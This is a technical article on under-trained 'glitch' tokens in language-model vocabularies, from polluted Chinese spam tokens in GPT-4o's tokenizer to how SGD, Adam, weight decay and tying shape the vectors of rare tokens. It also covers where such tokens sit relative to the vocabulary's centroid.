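OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, o200k, with GPT-4o in May 2024, partly to encode languages other than English more efficiently. Within days, the researcher Tianle Cai published a list of its longest Chinese tokens. MIT Technology Review reported that month that most of them were phrases from gambling and pornography. The longest means roughly "free Japanese porn video to watch". Experts told the magazine that inadequate data cleaning was the likely cause, and OpenAI did not respond to its questions.

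In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label every o200k token with more than two Chinese characters. They classed 773 as polluted: 459 from online gambling, 219 from adult content and 95 from unofficial game servers, video sites and miscellaneous junk. The preprint and the conference version both give this count. In the preprint, gambling and adult tokens make up over 40% of about 1,600 long Chinese tokens. The abstract of the conference version gives 23% of more than 3,500, but the table in that version still has the preprint's percentages.

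The researchers found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggested that its training text may have been cleaner. But that vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3's tokenizer adds 28,000 tokens to that vocabulary, and Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that even Llama 3 has only about 104 long Chinese tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a better comparison because it has roughly 10,000. A detector trained on the panel's labels flagged 17 of them, so a large Chinese vocabulary does not have to contain much spam.

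Spam can also appear on ordinary sites. Zhang and colleagues examined a Chinese news page in mC4, a public multilingual collection of web text. The page's main text was normal, but it had gambling phrases at the top and bottom, and one o200k gambling token occurred 67 times. A filter that classifies whole pages could easily let this one through.

They also tried to estimate how much spam OpenAI's data contained. They trained BPE tokenizers on four public datasets and fitted a curve that relates a token's number $i$ to its frequency,

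$$F(i) = e^{a} i^{b},$$

where $b$ is negative because later tokens are rarer. They then applied the curve to the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, token 185,946, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile, a large public dataset, at that rate and trained a new tokenizer. The name came out as token 181,497, close to the real number, while higher or lower rates gave clearly different results.

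The reproduction supports the arithmetic for a dataset like the Pile, but OpenAI's dataset may be quite different. When the researchers estimated the total share of polluted Chinese text in mC4, where they could check the answer, they got 3.13%, but the actual share was 2.14%. They also report that the actress's name occurs about 2.6 times as often as a common word for "hello", token 188,633. This seems to be a mistake, because the two token numbers are so close that the curve gives almost equal frequencies. The formula they cite also multiplies each frequency by the token's length in bytes, and the name has five characters to the greeting's two, which alone gives a ratio of 2.5.

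A more basic problem is that a vocabulary reflects the text used to train the tokenizer. It is evidence about the model's training text only if the two were similar, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they were for GPT-4o.

The model's behaviour is better evidence on that point. GPT-4o repeated 54.2% of the polluted tokens correctly, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese ones, and explained 43.7% correctly, compared with 88.0%. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary and so encodes these phrases as smaller pieces, repeated all of them, so GPT-4o's problem is with the tokens rather than the phrases themselves. But GPT-4o had almost certainly trained on some of these tokens, since it could explain over 40% of them. It also tended to answer one spam token with related ones, which suggests that it had learned which phrases appear together.

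Zhang and colleagues propose that the spam was in the data for GPT-4o's pretraining, the long first stage on raw text, but not in the data for the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. OpenAI may instead have cleaned the pretraining text after building the tokenizer and missed some of the spam. A version of GPT-4o from before the later stages would help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI has not released one.

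### Missing text or absorption by longer tokens

A string in the vocabulary might be rare in training for either of two reasons. The text that contained it may be missing from the model's data, as Rumbelow and Watkins suggested in 2023 of OpenAI's curation. Or the text may be there, but encoded with a longer token that contains the string. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* calls it unlikely that developers excluded most glitch tokens from the training data.

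The two explanations make different predictions about the parent. If a parent has absorbed the piece, the parent should be common and the model should handle it well. This is true of " practitioner" and "Fortunately", but not of the most famous cases. " SolidGoldMagikarp" has no parent that could have absorbed it. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted many of their glitch tokens into 14 nested families, such as "StreamerBot" inside "TPPStreamerBot", and in every family the longest token was also a glitch token.

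Comparing models that share a vocabulary is a stronger test, because the merges are identical and only the models and their training text differ. GPT-J and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, both use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2, against 67 in the largest GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were both trained on the Pile, had only 10. OLMo used that tokenizer with different training data and had 178. Absorption alone can't explain the jump from 10 to 178, since both models have nearly the same merges. The models also differ in size and design, and the library change may have affected OLMo's figure, but the differences are large and all in the expected direction.

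When the tokenizer and the model learn from the same text, one would expect the rarely seen tokens to be leftover pieces of longer words. The examples that Land and Bartolo give for GPT-NeoX fit this expectation. They are "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which are evidently pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit".

GPT-2 is closer to this case than is often assumed, because its tokenizer learned from WebText, the model's own training data. The usernames and web-page strings that Land and Bartolo list for GPT-2, such as " TheNitrome", " RandomRedditor", "InstoreAndOnline" and "embedreportprint", are all pieces of longer tokens. Their confirmed tokens include " SolidGoldMagikarp" for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2, so GPT-2 probably trained on some text containing that name. OpenWebText, a recreation of WebText, has no such text, but its makers may have extracted the text of web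 pages differently.

The same token can therefore be rare for different reasons in different models. In GPT-2, " TheNitrome" may be under-trained because the tokenizer merged it into the longer token " TheNitromeFan". If a model never trained on the counting forum, both tokens would be missing from its training data.

Text can be missing from training data without anyone having removed it deliberately. The Hall of Counters is a chart in the forum's description, so a program that saves whole web pages could collect it repeatedly, while one that extracts only the posts would omit it even without a rule against usernames. OpenAI never published GPT-3's training text, and the known failures are consistent with deliberate filtering, a difference in text extraction, or both.

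## What training does to the vectors of a rare token

The model scores every vocabulary entry at every position, so training changes a token's output vector at every step, even if the token never appears in the training text. With an untied input table, the token's input vector receives no gradient, because the model looks up only the rows for tokens in the text. Training affects the vectors of a very rare token in a similar way.

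### The push on the output vector

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss. At each position the loss is $L = -\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gave the correct next token. Written in logits, this is $-z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its slope with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Since $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, the gradient for the output vector is

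$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h.$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, takes a small step against the gradient. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h.$$

Training moves the vector of token $i$ towards the final state $h$ when $i$ is the correct answer. At every other position, it moves the vector away from $h$, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave $i$. If $i$ is never the correct answer, training only moves its vector away from $h$.

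This push weakens as it succeeds. Suppose that $h$ is the same at every step and that all the other logits stay fixed. Each step then lowers $z_i$ by $\eta\|h\|^2 p_i$. As long as $p_i$ is small, the softmax denominator hardly changes, so $p_i$ shrinks at the rate $\eta\|h\|^2 p_i^2$. Solving for $p_i$ after $t$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{p_i(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p_i(0)} + \eta\|h\|^2\,t.$$

The probability eventually falls like $1/t$ and the logit like $-\log t$. In the earlier three-token example, " attRot" had the output vector (−1, 1) and the final state was (2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the token's score develops as follows:

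| Steps | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | −3.0 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | −5.2 | 0.020% |
| 100,000 | −7.5 | 0.0020% |
| 1,000,000 | −9.8 | 0.0002% |

After the first thousand steps, it takes ten times as many steps to lower the logit by another 2.3.

### Why unseen tokens end up sharing a direction

In a real model the final state changes from position to position. After $T$ steps of SGD, the output vector of a token that was never correct is

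$$w_i(T) = w_i(0) - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{i,t}\,h_t.$$

Training subtracts the same final states from the vector of every such token. Only the weights $p_{i,t}$ differ, and they differ little between tokens to which the model assigns similarly low probabilities. In the example, a second unseen token might start at (1, −1), directly opposite " attRot". After 100,000 steps, the two vectors would be about (−3.6, −0.3) and (−2.4, −2.7), and their cosine similarity would have risen from −1 to 0.72.

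The example exaggerates the effect because its final state never varies. If a model's final states pointed evenly in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) analyzes when the pushes do not cancel. It calls a vector $v$ a uniformly negative direction if $v \cdot h < 0$ for every final state $h$ in the training data. If such a direction exists, moving the output vector of a token that never occurs further along it always reduces the loss, so the ideal output vector is infinitely long. The paper proves that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final states, the smallest convex shape containing them all, does not contain the origin.

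They argue that layer normalisation almost guarantees this condition. This rescaling, which many models apply to the final state, first shifts and scales the entries so that they add up to zero. It then multiplies entry $k$ by a learned number $g_k$ and adds a learned number $b_k$. Every final state must therefore satisfy

$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{g_k} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{g_k}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every text. Unless it is zero, either the vector with entries $1/g_k$ or its negative has the same negative dot product with every final state. Land and Bartolo similarly interpret the direction shared by untrained tokens as a learned constant that lets the model reliably give very negative logits to tokens that are never correct.

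The theorem describes the limit of endless training, and the logit falls so slowly under SGD that this limit is less informative about finite training. The constant could also be tiny compared with the length of the final states. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use a simpler normalisation that neither centres the entries nor adds $b_k$, so the argument does not cover them. Their final states may still lean towards one side, which is enough to give the pushes a common direction.

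Gao and colleagues extend the result to tokens that occur occasionally. Suppose a token appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of the sentences. Its best position then differs from the best position for a token that never appears by a squared distance of at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how sharply the loss curves in the sentences without the token, and $B$ and $\beta$ limit the size and curvature of the loss in the sentences with it. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so does the distance. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly all the same sentences, so their best positions should be close together. The bound requires $\alpha$ to be positive, which the loss alone does not guarantee when the ideal vector is infinitely long. A penalty on large weights would make it positive.

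### Input vectors and weight decay

In an untied model, the gradient for a token's input vector is zero whenever the token is absent from the training batch. An untrained token's input vector therefore keeps its random starting value, unless the developers use weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights slightly at each step. In its usual form, the rule multiplies a weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 0.99997, and after 100,000 steps

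$$0.99997^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05.$$

About 5% of the vector's original length remains, and its direction is unchanged. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the decay. If the rate follows the common cosine-shaped curve down to a tenth of its peak, it averages 55% of the peak, so about 19% of the length remains.

How much the input vector of an unseen token shrinks also depends on the form of weight decay. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) tested a version that multiplies weights by $1 - \lambda$ at each step, regardless of the learning rate, with $\lambda = 0.0001$. Over 100,000 steps, this would shrink the vector to about 0.005% of its original length.

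Developers have also made different choices about which weights to shrink. Land and Bartolo obtained the details for several open models from the people who built them:

| Model | Weight decay on input vectors | Input vectors of unseen tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX, Pythia | only on weights in use at that step | short, but clearly not zero |
| OLMo v1 | none | not near zero |
| OLMo v1.7 | on all | near zero |

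A short input vector therefore suggests that a token is rare in OLMo v1.7 but not in OLMo v1, and this difference affects any detection score based on length. In GPT-NeoX, the vectors of unseen tokens are short, presumably because they started short and the others grew.

With tied embeddings, each token has one vector for both input and output, so the output push changes it at every training step. The vector of a token that never appears in the training data therefore still moves away from its random start, and its position depends almost entirely on the token's role as a wrong answer. If the token later appears in a prompt, the first layer receives this vector as input. In an untied model, the first layer receives a short vector or random noise instead. The tied and untied vectors are both unfamiliar to the later layers, but there is no reason to expect them to cause the same failures.

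Weight decay could also harm tokens that do occur, since a rare token gets few updates to make up for the shrinkage. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using a BPE vocabulary of 32,005 tokens and various strengths of decay. They compared the ordinary average loss with one that counts every token type equally, however often it occurs:

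| Decay $\lambda$ | Average loss | Loss with token types weighted equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

The average loss rises by a third between the first row and the last, while the equally weighted loss more than doubles, so a developer who watches only the average would miss most of the damage. But a decay of 1.0 is ten times the strength in the worked example, and at 0.1 the effect is small. The losses were measured on the training text, 25,000 reviews that the models had almost memorised. Pinto and colleagues also applied decay to the whole model, so their results do not show how much of the harm came from the embeddings.

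*LLM Biases* (2026) describes a similar problem that does not depend on decay. In its mathematical model, a token's learning speed early in training is proportional to its frequency. Developers usually stop training when the average loss hardly improves, but rare tokens contribute so little to that average that they may still be under-trained.

### The narrow cone and the common shift

Gao and colleagues trained a Transformer, the standard type of language model, to translate English into German, using 4.5 million sentence pairs and tied embeddings. When they projected the learned vectors for the whole vocabulary onto two dimensions, the vectors lay in a narrow cone to one side of the origin, and nearly every pair had a positive cosine similarity. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word meanings, were spread around the origin, as were the output vectors of a small image classifier.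 Gao and colleagues called the cone "representation degeneration". The more general term is anisotropy, which means that the vectors point in some directions more than others. Its opposite is isotropy.

To widen the cone, they added a penalty on the average cosine similarity between vectors. This raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.30 to 28.38 for English–German and from 31.00 to 31.93 for German–English. Spreading the vectors out seems to help, but the penalty acts on all tokens, so the improvement does not show whether rare tokens had caused the cone.

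The cone is partly an effect of measuring from the origin. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu showed in 2021 that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centroid, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) recount in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. The centroid has moved away from the origin, and from there a distant ball of points looks like a narrow cone. Biś and colleagues attributed the movement to a "common enemy effect", in which the final state at each position pulls one vector towards it and pushes all the others away.

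### Freezing the rare tokens

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the role of rare tokens directly. They trained a six-layer Transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided its vocabulary by frequency into the top 30%, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%. In plots from early in training, the rare tokens separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed. They then repeated the training with the rare tokens' vectors frozen at their random starting values.

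They measured prediction by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They scored isotropy by adding up $e^{w_i \cdot a}$ over the tokens for various directions $a$ and dividing the smallest total by the largest. A score of 1 means the vectors favour none of those directions.

| | Normal training | Rare vectors frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
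| Perplexity, frequent tokens | 16.58 | 16.48 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 813.76 | 3,017.53 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 20.77 | 20.78 |
| Isotropy, frequent tokens | 0.426 | 0.840 |
| Isotropy, rare tokens | 0.198 | 0.831 |

The high isotropy of the frozen vectors means little, because random vectors have no preferred direction and short vectors score close to 1 whatever their directions. The change in the frequent tokens is more surprising, because Yu and colleagues trained those normally. Soon after they unfroze the rare vectors partway through training, the isotropy of the frequent ones fell. The rare tokens must therefore affect the others, presumably through the final states, which the model adjusts to fit all the output vectors together.

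Freezing also made the rare tokens almost four times harder to predict, since the model could no longer learn from the few places where they were correct. To separate the useful updates from the harmful ones, Yu and colleagues split the gradient for a rare token $r$ into three parts:

- **(a)** the pull towards final states where $r$ is the correct answer;
- **(b)** the push away from final states where the correct answer is a token outside the rare group;
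- **(c)** the push away from final states where the correct answer is another rare token.

They kept part (a) in every run. Switching off part (c) alone changed little, leaving the rare tokens at a perplexity of 645. Switching off part (b) cut that perplexity to roughly a tenth and restored most of the isotropy, so they identified part (b) as the main cause of the degeneration.

Their remedy weakens part (b), and for the very rarest tokens also part (c), by an amount that depends on how rarely the token has appeared recently. In a larger comparison, the remedy reduced the perplexity of rare tokens from 438.67 to 75.39, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The generated text contained 345 different rare tokens with the remedy and 91 without it, compared with 300 in the human-written text.

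This is the best causal evidence that the push on rare output vectors distorts the vocabulary, but it comes from tokens that do occur in the text. A token that never occurs should be improbable, and the push makes it so.

### The role of Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that the common enemy effect cannot move the mean output vector on its own. The factors $p_i - y_i$ always add up to zero over the vocabulary, because the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token is correct. In the three-token example with " cat" as the correct answer, they are −0.2786 for " cat", 0.2654 for " dog" and 0.0132 for " attRot". Under SGD, the pull on the correct token's vector therefore exactly balances the pushes on all the others, and the mean stays where it is.

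However, developers usually train language models with Adam, which adapts the step size to each weight. Adam keeps a running average of the weight's recent gradients and a running average of their squares, called the second moment. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the second moment. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the second moment for a token's vector is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets steps about 100 times larger for the same gradient. With these larger steps, the pushes on rare tokens outweigh the pull on the correct one, and the whole vocabulary drifts away from the final states.

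Their alternative, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary, so every token has the same effective learning rate. They compared it with standard Adam in tied models of several sizes:

| Parameters, training tokens | Optimiser | Test loss | Isotropy | Norm of mean vector | Correlation of length with frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M, 20B | Adam | 3.03 | 0.10 | 2.14 | −0.66 |
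| 125M, 20B | Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 2.6B, 52B | Adam | 2.257 | 0.51 | 0.68 | −0.44 |
| 2.6B, 52B | Coupled Adam | 2.273 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2.6B, 210B | Adam | 2.131 | 0.34 | 0.96 | −0.52 |
| 2.6B, 210B | Coupled Adam | 2.129 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The change in geometry is large and consistent. The effect on prediction is much smaller and depends on the amount of training data. Coupled Adam did worse in the 52-billion-token run and barely better with four times as much text. Each of the larger runs was done only once, so the 0.002 difference in the last pair could be chance.

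The last column matters most for glitch tokens. Rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors under standard Adam and shorter ones under Coupled Adam. The text and architecture were the same, so the optimiser alone can determine whether a tied model's rare tokens lie relatively far from or near the origin.

The drift of the centroid may also matter less for the model's predictions than for its geometry, since a shift shared by all output vectors changes every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In 2026, Stollenwerk and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean output vector after every training step, which changes only the rounding errors. Very large logits make those errors worse and can cause training to fail. Centring made this much less likely in their small models at high learning rates. With tied embeddings the drift matters more, because it also moves the input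 vectors.

### A faster fall for tokens that never occur

Adam has a second effect, which centring does not remove. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that the logarithmic fall derived above is specific to SGD. Under SGD, the gradient on an unseen token shrinks as the token's probability falls. Adam divides the gradient by a measure of its recent size, so the steps stay large.

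The effect is easiest to see in sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by a fixed amount. With a step size of 0.001, it would lower the logit of " attRot" by 0.003 with each update. The logit would reach −7.5 after about 2,200 updates and −301 after 100,000.

To test this in a trained network, Kar built an artificial language with 2,048 tokens and gave a small untied model a vocabulary of 4,096, so that half of the entries never occurred. After 20,000 steps, the unused entries had these average log-probabilities ($\beta_2$ sets how long Adam remembers squared gradients, with values nearer to 1 giving a longer memory):

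| Optimiser | Average log-probability | Roughly one in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −13.2 | 540,000 |
| SGD with momentum | −13.5 | 730,000 |
| Adam with weight decay 0.1, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −20.5 | 800 million |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | −21.7 | 2.7 billion |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −27.4 | 790 billion |

The fairest comparison is between Adam and Coupled Adam, because they used the same learning rate. Adam adds a small constant $\varepsilon$, typically $10^{-8}$, to the divisor. Once the gradients are far smaller than $\varepsilon$, the divisor stops shrinking and the fall under Adam changes from linear back to logarithmic.

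Tokens that occur rarely can also end up with too little probability. Each appearance produces one large gradient, which inflates Adam's divisor just when the token's logit should rise. The divisor then shrinks before the next appearance, so the small gradients that lower the logit in between have more effect. In Kar's model with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, tokens that appeared in fewer than about one batch in twenty typically received a fifteenth of the probability that their frequency justified. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the bias almost disappeared.

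Large language models train on millions of tokens per batch, so Kar expects the bias to affect only extremely rare tokens in these models. Under-trained tokens are that rare. If each batch holds four million tokens, a token that occurs 1,000 times in a trillion appears in about one batch in 250, while Adam's running average of squared gradients covers only about 20 batches when $\beta_2 = 0.95$. But the gradients between the token's appearances may be so small that $\varepsilon$ suppresses most of the effect. Nobody has measured the bias in a large model.

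Adam's scaling helps rare tokens too. When a token first appears in an untied model, Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and its usual momentum moves each entry of the input vector by up to about six times the learning rate in total, even if the gradient is small. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 0.0018. If the entries start at a typical size of 0.02, a dozen appearances that push in the same direction could change the vector by as much as its original length. This may be why models handle some tokens tolerably well after only a few dozen occurrences.

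### Where the explanations compete

The common enemy effect and the explanation from Adam mainly concern different things. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk explain why the centroid of the whole vocabulary moves. Unseen tokens can gather on one side even if the centroid stays still, as long as frequent tokens move the other way. Kar's experiment supports this. With Coupled Adam, the mean logit stayed at zero, yet the probability of the unused entries fell from about one in 4,000 at the start to one in 540,000. A well-centred vocabulary may therefore still contain a tight group of untrained tokens.

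It is less clear whether rare tokens are the original cause of anisotropy. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) examined ByT5 and CANINE-c, two models that work with bytes or characters and so have no long list of rare word pieces. Their internal states were even more anisotropic than those of models with ordinary tokens. A model computes these states as it processes text, and they are separate from its vocabulary vectors, so the result does not contradict the freezing experiment. But it suggests that final states may lean to one side for reasons unrelated to rare tokens. In that case the lean would come first and cause training to push unseen tokens in a common direction, although Yu and colleagues' results show that the rare tokens then make the geometry worse for other tokens.

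Tying may also contribute. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite a 2024 finding by Machina and Mercer that large Pythia models, which are untied, are more isotropic than comparable models. They suspect that tying caused the remaining shift in their own largest Coupled Adam run, where the mean vector still reached a norm of 0.49, but they did not train an untied version to check.

Later training does not necessarily repair this. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured isotropy in BART, a model for tasks such as summarising, and found 0.851 for the most frequent 30% of the vocabulary and 0.515 for the rarest 20%. Most of the nearest neighbours of the token " everlasting" were unrelated to its meaning. Training from scratch on news summaries squeezed the vectors into a cone. Further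 training of the existing model on the same data did not, but it still left the rare tokens separate from the frequent ones. Removing the directions that the vectors had in common before this further training made the vocabulary look more even at first, but the vectors then collapsed into a cone as training went on.

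## Where the vectors of rare tokens gather: centre, edge or neither

Training pushes the output vectors of unseen tokens in a common direction, so one would expect them to cluster. It is harder to predict where that cluster lies relative to the other tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins measured this in three models that share GPT-2's vocabulary by calculating the distance from each token's vector to the centroid of all 50,257 vectors.

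### One vocabulary, three arrangements

GPT-J has separate input and output vectors, and its distances are for the input vectors. The two GPT-2 models use the same vectors for input and output, so their distances apply to both. The token for the byte 0xC1 is a useful reference because that byte never occurs in UTF-8 text, so the token is certainly untrained.

| Model | Vectors | Nearest token | Average | Farthest token | Byte 0xC1 | " TheNitrome" |
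| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | input | 0.062 | 1.003 | 1.309 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| GPT-2 small | tied | 1.531 | 3.391 | 5.569 | 1.535 | 1.536 |
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 1.099 | 1.838 | 3.340 | 3.327 | 3.324 |

In GPT-J, the untrained byte and " TheNitrome" are almost exactly at the centroid. In GPT-2 small, they are closer to the centroid than almost any other token, but still at 45% of the average distance, so no token is near the centre. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, they are near the outer edge, and the tokens closest to the centroid are ordinary ones such as "'re", " It" and " There".

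Within each model, the two distances differ by less than 0.004, so " TheNitrome" is probably about as untrained as the byte. *Glitch Token Catalog* counts how many of 20,610 OpenWebText files contain each token and finds that GPT-2's rarest tokens overlap heavily with the known glitch tokens.

Five of the 21 entries that Rumbelow and Watkins list as nearest to the centroid in the small GPT-2 model are among the 20 that they list as farthest from it in the large one, even though OpenAI trained both models on the same text.

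The pattern is clearest in GPT-J. The 50 tokens nearest to its centroid, which Rumbelow and Watkins listed in their first post, include all 13 of the bytes that UTF-8 never uses. These bytes lie between 0.0626 and 0.0640 from the centroid. Fifteen strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " attRot", " Adinida" and " TheNitromeFan", lie at almost the same distances, from 0.0618 to 0.0642. GPT-J probably trained on these strings rarely or never. The tokens " davidjl" (0.068), "TPPStreamerBot" (0.108) and "reportprint" (0.145) are farther out and may have occurred a few times in the training data.

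In GPT-2 small, glitch tokens are among both the closest tokens to the centroid and the farthest from it. Four of the 20 farthest tokens are on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of glitch tokens: "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "natureconservancy" and "isSpecialOrderable". Most of the others are not glitch tokens, but several are word endings such as "theless", "lihood" and "enegger". A token may need a long output vector if it is almost certain in one context and almost impossible everywhere else, which is probably true of word endings and strings from a shop's page code. Nobody has tested whether this is why these tokens lie so far out.

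### The shape of GPT-J's cloud

*Mapping the semantic void* gives more measurements for GPT-J's input vectors. Most have a norm of about 2, and their centroid is 1.718 from the origin. In a random sample of 10 million pairs of tokens, the average distance between the two tokens is 1.419.

These figures fit a simple picture, in which each ordinary vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The shared part is the centroid, and the individual part has a length of about 1. If the individual parts are at right angles to the centroid and to one another, the typical norm and the typical distance between tokens should be

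$$\sqrt{1.718^2 + 1.003^2} \approx 1.99, \qquad \sqrt{2}\times 1.003 \approx 1.42,$$

which is very close to what the post measured. A token's distance from the centroid is then simply the length of its individual part. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", that part is about 6% of the usual length.

The 13 unused bytes are 1.7 away from the origin, almost exactly at the centroid. This complicates Rumbelow and Watkins's suggestion, which *Mapping the semantic void* describes as the consensus, that the vectors of glitch tokens may have stayed close to their random starting values. Their suggestion makes sense for an untied input table, in which unseen tokens receive no gradient. But random starting vectors normally scatter around the origin, and weight decay would only bring them closer to it.

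The shared part must therefore have reached these tokens in some other way. The training code may have added one learned vector to every token's embedding and saved the sums in the published table. Unseen tokens would then have this shared vector plus whatever remained of their random initial values. They would lie near the centroid because the individual parts of the ordinary tokens point in many directions and nearly cancel out when averaged.

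Some tokens near GPT-J's centroid are not known glitch tokens. According to *Mapping the semantic void*, about 1,000 tokens are unusually close to the centroid and about 500 are unusually far away, and glitch tokens make up the vast majority of these outliers. The published list of glitch tokens is too short for that to be true of it, with only 141 entries, and none of them is among the 20 farthest tokens. Some ordinary tokens also seem to lie well inside the cloud. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* tested GPT-J's vectors along three million random directions. Of the first 93 vocabulary entries, which are letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 were never the outermost token.

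### Why the same tokens are nearest to so many clusters

A short calculation shows how the strange tokens could be nearest to the centres of so many k-means clusters that they did not belong to. Suppose that the centroid of the whole vocabulary is at the origin, and that a cluster has $m$ members of length 1. If every two members have a cosine similarity of $c$, the cluster's centre $g$ satisfies

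$$\|g\|^2 = \frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)c.$$

Each member is $\sqrt{1 - \|g\|^2}$ from the centre, and a token at the origin is $\|g\|$ from it. For a cluster of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Cosine similarity between members | Distance of members from centre | Distance of a token at the origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

With a similarity of 0.3, the token at the origin is much closer to the cluster's centre than any member is. The members are all on the same side of the vocabulary, but each also has a large component of its own, and these components cancel out when the vectors are averaged to find the centre. The token at the origin has no such component, and it remains the nearest to the centre until the similarity reaches about 0.49.

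If the vocabulary contained the first two clusters in the table, k-means would assign the token at the origin to the looser cluster, whose centre is 0.34 away, even though that token is also the nearest one to the other cluster's centre. In practice, Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the strange tokens tended to gather in a few clusters of their own.

A token can produce the effect without being exactly at the centre. In GPT-2 small, " TheNitrome" is at 0.45 times the average distance from the centroid. If it lies at right angles to the direction of the cluster with similarity 0.3, it is $\sqrt{0.314 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.72$ from that cluster's centre, which is still less than 0.83. For GPT-2 XL, where the factor is 1.81, the same calculation gives about 1.9, so the strange tokens would almost never be the nearest to the centre of an ordinary cluster.

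Central tokens are also close to individual tokens. In GPT-J, a token at the centroid is about 1.0 from a typical token, while two typical tokens are about 1.4 apart. Cosine distances give the same ordering, at roughly 0.14 and 0.25. Rumbelow and Watkins encountered this when they tried to explain why GPT-3 kept writing " newcom". In the models they could examine, the tokens nearest to " newcom" included many glitch tokens, but they found similar lists for almost every token they tried, so the result was less significant than it first looked.

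Readers recognised this as hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data. As the number of dimensions grows, a few points ("hubs") become near neighbours of a disproportionate number of others, and points near the centre are the most likely to become hubs. One reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's first post thought hubness made the discovery unremarkable, and gave the example of a music search system that returned Joni Mitchell's "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter" confusingly often.

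Hubness explains why the same few tokens kept appearing in the searches. But it would apply to any token near the centre, including one the model handles well, so it can't explain the failures. It also doesn't explain why untrained tokens are near the centre in two of the models and far from it in the third.

### The three-shot repetition test

Rumbelow and Watkins also looked for a link between position and behaviour. They gave each model three worked examples of copying, using the strings "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", and then asked it to copy a fourth string. They tested 85 glitch tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits:

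| Model | Glitch tokens | English words | Nonsense strings | Untrained tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82% | 89% | near the centroid |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98% | 94% | far from it |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100% | 100% | near the centroid |

GPT-2 XL was far better than GPT-J at copying the glitch tokens, although GPT-J is much bigger and copied everything else perfectly. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid might make a token harder to repeat.

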